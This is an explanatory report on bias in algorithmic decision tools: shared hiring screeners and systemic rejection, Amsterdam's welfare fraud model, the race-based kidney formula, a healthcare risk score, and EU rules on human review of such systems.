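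Pruss (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania made even less use of a tool the state had introduced to help them with sentencing. In interviews with 23 judges and other court officials, the judges overwhelmingly said they ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Pruss attributes this mostly to how the courts worked rather than to a general distrust of algorithms. Counties had different customs for the reports that judges read before sentencing, the state had weakened the tool after years of opposition, and judges received little information about it. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges had to give a reason for departing from the bail recommendation.

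Staff may also fail to carry out the assessments. In Catalonia, 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, and 5,785 of them had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Staff had either never assessed them or let an assessment expire after six months. The 95% agreement the Catalan official described can apply only to assessed prisoners.

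Resisting a biased tool can limit its harm, but it does not make decisions fair. A judge who ignores a biased score may rely on an equally biased impression of the defendant. Staff who secretly adjust the tool's inputs also corrupt the data that a developer might use to build the next version.

Organisations do sometimes abandon a tool. In 2018 Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol, which analysed the text of robbery reports to detect false ones, and said that it was more than 90% accurate. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) reports that the police stopped using it in October 2024 because its results were not valid in court. VeriPol may have been easier to give up than VioGén because less depended on it. Martínez Garay's team had found it hard to establish whether police were using VeriPol consistently. In May 2026 VioGén's risk levels still determined which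 protection measures police had to provide, according to Sistema VioGén's *Datos estadísticos* (2026), so the ministry could not switch VioGén off without first deciding how else to allocate that protection.

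## What happens when many employers use the same screening tool

The applicant who scored 58 at the engineering firm can apply elsewhere, and another employer may not mind a career break. But if that employer has bought the same software, it will probably reject her for the same reason. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone grows the same crop. Systemic rejection means that one person is rejected from every position they apply to.

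Imagine four employers that each reject 40% of applicants, and 1,000 people who each apply to all four.

| How the employers decide | Chance of rejection by all four | People rejected everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.6% | 26 |
| Identically | 40% | 400 |

In both cases, each employer rejects 400 people and the average applicant receives 1.6 rejections. An auditor who looked at only one employer's records could not tell the two cases apart.

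### A better tool that leaves both firms worse off

The tool that everyone else uses may be more accurate than an employer's own recruiters, which would be a good reason to buy it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that employers can still end up with weaker staff. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm uses either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking if they both use it.

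In an invented example of how this can go wrong, one applicant in a large pool is outstanding. A recruiter ranks that person first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks the person too low for either firm to hire. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring that applicant.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
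| This firm uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it, and each has a 35% chance. Each would have had a 37.5% chance if both had kept their recruiters, because a second recruiter can find the person the first one missed, while two firms with the same ranking make the same mistake.

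A sufficiently good algorithm avoids the problem. If it were right 80% of the time in this example, the firms would do better by sharing it than by using two recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) also proves that when firms choose their tools selfishly, the people they hire are worth at least half as much, in total, as under the best possible arrangement. (Robert Kleinberg co-wrote this paper; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 one.) The proof assumes that a tool is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A tool that is biased against a group may break that assumption, and the loss can then exceed half.

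### What repeated exclusion does to applicants

In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman considered how shared screening tools affect applicants. A model might learn from a handful of bad cases that graduates of one small college make poor employees. Creel and Hellman argue that a single employer using this model is foolish but does not wrong the graduates, because employers have no general duty to choose staff efficiently. If most employers in an industry use it, however, the graduates lose a large share of their opportunities, and a harm that serious needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, since it does not even help the employers. This objection applies even if the model treats the sexes and races equally.

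Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates are left without a job whether or not the firms use the same ranking, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere takes the next person on its list.

A shared algorithm changes which applicants miss out. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a job market in which the strongest applicants almost always find a job if many firms judge them independently, because at least one firm is likely to recognise their ability. When the firms share an algorithm, some of these applicants go unhired and weaker applicants take their places. But the applicants who are hired are more likely to get their first choice, because anyone who scores highly at one firm scores highly at all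 of them.

This argument is a strong reply to the claim that shared tools must cause unemployment. Creel and Hellman's concern is harder to dismiss if the same people miss out on jobs year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would happen, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. They are more persuaded by the objection that a shared algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, so employers learn less about the others.

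When employers share a screening tool, they can lose the feedback that would reveal its mistakes. If four employers each have an independent 40% chance of rejecting a woman with a career break, there is a 97% chance that at least one will let her through. An employer that hires her finds out how well she works. If all four use the same tool and it rejects her, none of them finds out, and the vendor never gets the performance rating that could correct its model.

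### Four million applications to one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), including Creel, tested these ideas on real screening decisions. They analysed 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics scored all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022, and supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to veto the findings.

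Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5, which was 58% of applicants on average. If someone applied to another client within 330 days, pymetrics reused their stored results.

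An employer's existing staff therefore served as the pattern for its new staff. If past managers had hired few people from some group, the model could learn from that even though it was given no CVs or names. Sarah Bana suggests in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that this may have contributed to the racial gaps the study found, but the researchers had no data on the employers' workforces.

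### Racial gaps that disappear in the total

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled figures.

But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, 10.62% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, even though pymetrics tries to remove group differences from every model. These positions received 25.87% (39,986) of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) mistakenly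 reports these shares of applications, rounded to 26% and 15%, as shares of applicants. About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with an adverse impact on their group.

A total can hide such gaps. In this invented example, a quarter of each group applies to a position where the model is biased against Black applicants.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
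|---|---|---|---|
| Fair positions | 450 of 750 (60%) | 450 of 750 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Biased position | 90 of 250 (36%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Total | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.90 |

The real gaps were also large where they occurred. If the models had recommended Black applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, or 29 in every 100. The shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320 applications.

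When researchers test hundreds of positions, some low ratios could occur by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position only if its gap was statistically significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown an adverse impact on Black applicants.

Missing data are a bigger problem, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers think they underestimated the total harm, since they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the American test is only a benchmark. The study could not assess whether the games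 measured something the jobs required, and an adverse impact can be lawful if they did.

The study cannot establish that these tools increase racial bias, because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their summary for Stanford HAI that the tools do increase it. Bana told Smith, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

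### Rejected from every position

Only about 16% of the applicants applied to more than one position through pymetrics. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4%, or about 21 people, received none.

These rates are much higher than a rough calculation would predict. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if decisions were independent, an applicant to four positions would be rejected from all of them about 3% of the time. For ten positions, the figure would be 0.02%, or less than one person in 522. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rate of each position a person had applied to. Observed systemic rejection was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

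The researchers found 42 models that were each used by more than one company, but few people applied to two companies that shared a model. More often, applicants were rejected again because different models gave similar weight to the same stored game results.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Those companies used a mixture of human and algorithmic screening. Among applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard from none of the companies, compared with the 33.3% expected if the companies had decided independently. With ten applications, the figures were 3.2% and 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the results did not differ significantly from those expected from independent decisions.

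### Were these applicants simply unsuited?

Employers can reject the same people without sharing a tool, because some applicants are weaker than others. If 200 of 1,000 applicants have an 80% chance of rejection at any employer and the other 800 have a 30% chance, the average rejection rate is still 40%. But if four employers assess everyone separately, about 88 applicants will be rejected by all four, compared with 26 in the first example. So systemic rejection above the baseline does not by itself show that a shared vendor is at fault.

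The comparison with the earlier experiment doesn't settle this, because Kline and his colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ much more, so their rejections might have been linked even at employers with nothing in common. The reanalysis also had to treat several slightly different CVs as one person if they shared a name and certain other details.

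For a better test, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through all the models it could still use, and got results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, so nobody in the sample was unsuited to every job by pymetrics' own standards.

That person still failed with 443 models and might have been a weak candidate for most of the jobs. The researchers had no independent measure of anyone's ability, so they could not tell whether the models were right. A sample of 939 could also easily miss a rare problem. If 0.3% of all applicants would have failed with every model, that would be about 10,000 people.

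Because applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, the researchers also simulated a smaller search. They gave each person a random selection of the models that had assessed people with similar applications. To bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, a person had to apply for 25 positions, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

These results concern recommendations, not final hiring decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because the average position had 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. They also cite research in which recruiters who had fewer applications to read shortlisted 18–31% of low-ranked candidates. If four employers each independently shortlisted even 18% of the applicants pymetrics did not recommend, an applicant recommended to none of them would have a 55% chance of reaching at least one shortlist.

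### Different language models, similar rejections

The pymetrics data end in 2022 and cover one vendor's games, so they may not represent the language models that many employers now use to read CVs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that using different language models makes employers' decisions only somewhat more independent, because the models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

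Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had decided independently, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have received none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the source of this agreement by asking ten models from different companies to choose between pairs of invented candidates. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a system for predicting text into a useful assistant. The share of candidates rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. After post-training, the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by age, race and sex, mostly because post-training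 had made the models less likely to choose older candidates.

Post-training also made the models better at matching candidates' skills and experience to the job, which probably explains much of their agreement. An employer would have good reason to prefer the post-trained models, even though the employer would then be more likely to reject the same people as its competitors. Bone and colleagues tested only models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so they did not measure how closely the largest commercial systems agree.

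## Why correcting the model once is often not enough

Suppose the engineering firm finds an unjustified gap of 10 percentage points between men's and women's interview rates, and a developer repairs the screening model so that the gap disappears. The gap may return, because the managers may still dislike career breaks and their decisions will train the next model. Even if the managers have changed their minds, the old records and the recruiters' habits may remain the same.

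The earlier recurrence, with four fifths of the bias carrying over and 2 points added each round, can represent both situations:

b(t+1) = 0.8·b(t) + 2

Left alone, the gap rests at 10 points. The table starts from there and compares three repairs.

| Rounds after the repair | Bias reset to zero, source remains | Source removed, old bias remains | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
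| 2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0 |

After five rounds, two thirds of the bias has come back if the firm only reset it, and one third remains if the firm only removed its source. But a firm that measured the gap one round after the repair would find 2 points after the reset and 8 after removing the source, and might well choose the reset even though most of the bias later returns.

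### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing a machine learning model, Smart Check, to make this decision instead. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

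Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on its own data. They published the results in 2025 in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and a joint article, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*.

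Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and how many addresses they had on file, but not on sex, nationality or age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The city judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged for investigation.

| Who or what flagged applicants | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
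|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in a test without consequences for applicants | Non-Dutch (30% more likely than Dutch); non-Western (almost twice as likely as Western) | Men (14% more likely than women) |
| Model after the repair, in tests | Almost no difference | The city did not try to correct this |
| Repaired model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women (22% more likely than men) |

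The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose investigators had marked 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. The developer counts each marked Western case as 1.25 cases and each marked non-Western case as 0.83, then swaps these weights for the unmarked cases. Each group now has the equivalent of 50 marked and 50 unmarked cases, so the data no longer contain an overall link between nationality and suspicion. But reweighting does not change the investigators' individual judgements, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

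In tests, the reweighted model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost equally and seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then used it on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny, and was biased in the opposite direction from the first model.

### Why the bias came back reversed

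Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff was probably too low, which would explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the cutoff, but a low cutoff does not explain why Dutch applicants and women now fared worse.

Chance may have contributed. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, about 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of bias if there were more wrongful flags. Chance can also make a biased model look fair in a test.

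The pilot's bias ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own. That could be a coincidence, but city staff supplied the labels the model learned from and also judged whether its flags were right. If their judgement was biased, both the model and the test of it could be wrong.

Smart Check fits the first column of the recurrence only loosely. The city corrected the model and left the human judgements behind it unchanged. But under the recurrence, the old bias against non-Dutch applicants would return, whereas the pilot produced a bias against Dutch applicants. The city also stopped before training a new model on the pilot's results, so no feedback loop had time to develop. The case better supports the more modest claim that equal treatment in one set of past applications may not carry over to the next. Similarly, the hiring vendor pymetrics tried to remove group differences from every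 model, but there was still adverse impact for some positions.

### Fair by which measure?

The city also had to choose which measure to equalise. Lighthouse Reports gives several for the first model, and some of their results conflict.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants, the share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of applicants who did not need investigating, the share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
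| Of flagged applicants, the share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the third measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The figures imply that city staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. While those rates differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot treat the two groups equally on both of the first two measures. If it wrongly flags 10 out of every 100 applicants in each group, those 10 come from the 40 non-Dutch applicants who should have been left alone, but from 53 such Dutch applicants.

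Amsterdam chose the first measure on the reasonable argument that a needless investigation harms the person investigated. But after the reweighting, the difference on the third measure grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for migrants as a whole could leave a hard-to-detect bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

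The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and his team wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

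Stopping the model did not make the process fair, because the city went back to the caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center article. The pilot may not help much in comparing the caseworkers with the model, because accounts of it conflict. The article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, which left the city with nothing to compare it with.

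### A kidney formula and the waiting time it cost

The second column of the recurrence, where the source is gone but the old bias remains, has a close parallel in American medicine. From 1999, widely used formulas estimated higher kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test result, age and sex. These were clinical equations, not machine learning. Researchers had fitted a few coefficients to patient data, and nobody retrained the formulas on the decisions that followed.

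The formulas produce an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, from the level of creatinine, a waste product. The adjustment for Black patients raised the estimate by 21% in one formula and 16% in its successor, according to *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024). The original justification was that Black people have more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a misconception without evidence.

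A patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose eGFR would be 18 without the adjustment has a result of 20.9 once 16% is added, so they do not qualify until the unadjusted figure falls to 17.2. If it falls by 2 points a year, the patient starts waiting about 1.4 years later than a white patient whose kidneys are equally damaged.

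In September 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that leaves out race (*NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*, 2021). The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based formulas for transplant purposes from July 2022. But patients already on the waiting list kept their old starting dates, and changing them took a separate rule, in force from January 2023. Under that rule, every transplant programme had a year to identify the Black candidates who should have qualified sooner and apply to have their lost waiting time restored (UNOS, *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*).

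Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates got time back, according to HealthDay's summary of a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. They got back a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years.

Without that rule, the disadvantage would have lasted longer than the recurrence suggests. In the table, a fifth of the old bias disappears each round, but a patient's lost waiting time does not shrink while the patient remains on the list, so g is 1 for that patient.

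### Who could not get the time back

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The formula had not delayed some of the others, because doctors found their kidney disease only after their kidneys had failed. But some may have qualified without being able to prove it. Khazanchi suggested that some transplant centres had more resources than others to search for test results, which could be years old and held by a different health system.

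Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of the 274 Black patients identified as candidates for a credit at one large centre in Chicago received one. For another 104, the centre could find no suitable laboratory result. The remaining 61 had died, left the list or already had a transplant by the time the centre considered their cases. Some clinics elsewhere have reportedly erased old results calculated with the race-based formula, removing the evidence patients need to correct its effects.

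The credits seem to have helped. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings after the rule took effect and then levelled off, with no significant change for other patients. However, the study compared rates before and after the rule rather than running a randomised trial, and transplants were becoming more common overall. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that 7,484 of the patients with restored time received a kidney during the study, but many of them would have received one anyway, so the rule did not cause all of those transplants.

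On its own, the new formula had less visible effects. Cusick and colleagues studied records from 547,194 adults at Stanford Health Care, which switched formulas in December 2021. Black patients' estimates fell by 10% on average, and 18% of their results moved to a more severe stage of disease. Yet their referrals to kidney specialists did not increase. The rate was 34 per 10,000 patients each quarter, compared with an estimated 38 under the old formula. The rate of visits to specialists was almost unchanged, at 188 compared with an estimated 189.

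Only 5% of the patients were Black, so the estimates are imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall in referrals to a 23% rise. Most changes in stage were also between the two mildest stages, where a doctor has little reason to refer anyone. Doctors consider other test results and illnesses too. And a more accurate number cannot shorten the typical wait between referral and a clinic visit, which grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023.

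The new formula removed an unjustified rule about race, but it still has some statistical bias. In validation studies, it underestimated kidney function in Black patients and overestimated it in others.

### Changing what the model predicts

One technical change can sometimes remove most of a bias. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated team of nurses. At the hospital studied, patients scoring in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme, and doctors considered others scoring above the 55th percentile.

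The algorithm had no information about race, and it predicted next year's medical costs, as it was built to do, about equally well for Black and white patients. But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably partly because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. Even accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

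The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same data and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

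Obermeyer and colleagues also trained models of their own on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. But the model that predicted chronic conditions was less effective at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted cost.

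These results come from predictions on existing records. The researchers did not measure whether the new index led more Black patients to join a care programme or improved their health. The paper also has no results from the use of a better version, which they were developing with the manufacturer when it was published. The 84% is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias, but it does not show how much bias remained in practice.

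There is some reason to expect that better scores would have changed who got care. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, so doctors had corrected very little of the bias themselves. If enrolment keeps following the scores that closely, fairer scores should make it fairer.

The new target could still cause problems later. Patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record, so a count of conditions can understate their needs. If the programme keeps people well, their conditions will flare up less often, which could lead the next model to rate similar patients as needing less help.

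### When one repair can be enough

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the scores with evidence that did not come from them, because the hospital held diagnoses and laboratory results for its patients whether or not they had joined the programme. Amsterdam could not do the same because it had only its own staff's judgements about which applications deserved investigation.

One technical repair can be enough if it removes the source of the bias, the data used to build and test the repair do not depend on the old decisions, and no earlier harm needs a separate remedy. Suppose the engineering firm's software misreads the dates in one type of file and so records career breaks that some applicants never had. The developer fixes the date reader and checks it against the original CVs. If the firm has never retrained the model on its own rejections, this removes the bias, though the firm would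 still need to reconsider the applicants it wrongly rejected. If it has retrained the model on those rejections, the developer must also correct the false career breaks in the stored records.

How much the old records matter depends on g. Once the source of the bias is gone, a 10-point bias falls to 0.4 points in two rounds if g is 0.2, but 7.7 points remain after five rounds if g is 0.95.

Problems can also arise outside a repaired model, such as when recruiters override its fair recommendations or a fairness rule harms people later. If the bias comes from the managers' own dislike of career breaks, the developer cannot remove that source by changing the model. The firm could still limit the damage by repeating the correction. In the recurrence, resetting the bias after every round keeps it at or below 2 points, while resetting it every five rounds lets it climb to 6.7 before each reset.

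## Whether human review corrects biased systems

The engineering firm could also keep its biased model and rely on the recruiter to catch the mistakes. In human review, a person examines an AI system's output and has the power to change the decision. European law relies heavily on human review, which appeals to lawmakers because they do not have to predict a model's errors or choose a measure of fairness in advance.

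### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

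The word "solely" leaves a gap in Article 22. The article applies if the engineering firm's software rejects everyone who scores below 60, but if a recruiter clicks "confirm" on each rejection, the firm can argue that a person decided. Data protection authorities in the EU reject that argument when the human step is only a formality, but applicants can rarely see how carefully the recruiter considered their case.

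The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no recourse, because the agency could deny making a decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

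The court did not set a percentage for strong reliance. In this case, the German court had found that a bad score almost always led to refusal. Because the test depends on how a lender uses the score, the same score could fall under Article 22 at one bank and outside it at another.

The EU is revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council will next negotiate with the other EU institutions, so Article 22 still applies in its current form.

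The AI Act has more detailed rules for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias explicitly and requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

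Awareness alone may not stop reviewers from following a biased system. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, most participants noticed the AI's mistakes but still followed many of them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a software vendor can show the engineering firm's recruiter a warning but cannot give the recruiter more than six hours to read 300 applications.

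Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined hiring systems that vendors build on another company's language model. They warn that even the vendor may lack technical information about that model, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system meaningfully.

Article 15 covers feedback loops only in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The engineering firm's model stays fixed until a developer retrains it a year later, so the firm could argue that it does not continue to learn, even though the model's rejections still shape the next version.

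### When the duties start to apply

Organisations do not have to meet these high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | From 2 December 2027 |
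| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. If a private employer starts using a biased hiring tool in November 2027 and nobody changes its design significantly, the Article 14 duties may never apply to it. The GDPR and anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

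The same regulation relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The separate requirement for competent, trained reviewers of high-risk systems remains.

### The argument that review rules protect bad systems

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that most of them rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. Requiring review can then do harm by reassuring officials and the public. It can let governments adopt flawed algorithms without having to defend them, and leave front-line staff to take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

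Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show with evidence that its reviewers can do what the policy expects of them, before it uses one. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

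There is also a good case for review, because a recruiter can consider information the model doesn't receive, for example by reading an applicant's explanation of a career break or phoning a former employer. Applicants who want to challenge a decision need someone with the authority to change it. Without the recruiter, the model would still be biased and none of its mistakes would be corrected.

These arguments rest on different comparisons. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 applicants and a reviewer reverses 30 of those rejections. The review has helped, compared with letting the model decide alone. But suppose the firm would have abandoned the model if it couldn't promise a review, and its recruiters would then have wrongly rejected only 50 people. In that case, 20 more people miss out on an interview because of the promise. Experiments on reviewers can measure how many wrong rejections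 they reverse, but not whether a review rule encouraged an organisation to adopt the system.

### An experiment with hiring and banking professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human review with real people as applicants and a real model in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The researchers, most of them at the European Commission, recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. For the hiring version, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. For the lending version, each received a sum of money, which the researchers tripled, and chose how much of it to pay back.

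The researchers trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The discriminatory AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI did not use gender or nationality.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the discriminatory one. Those with AI saw its grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

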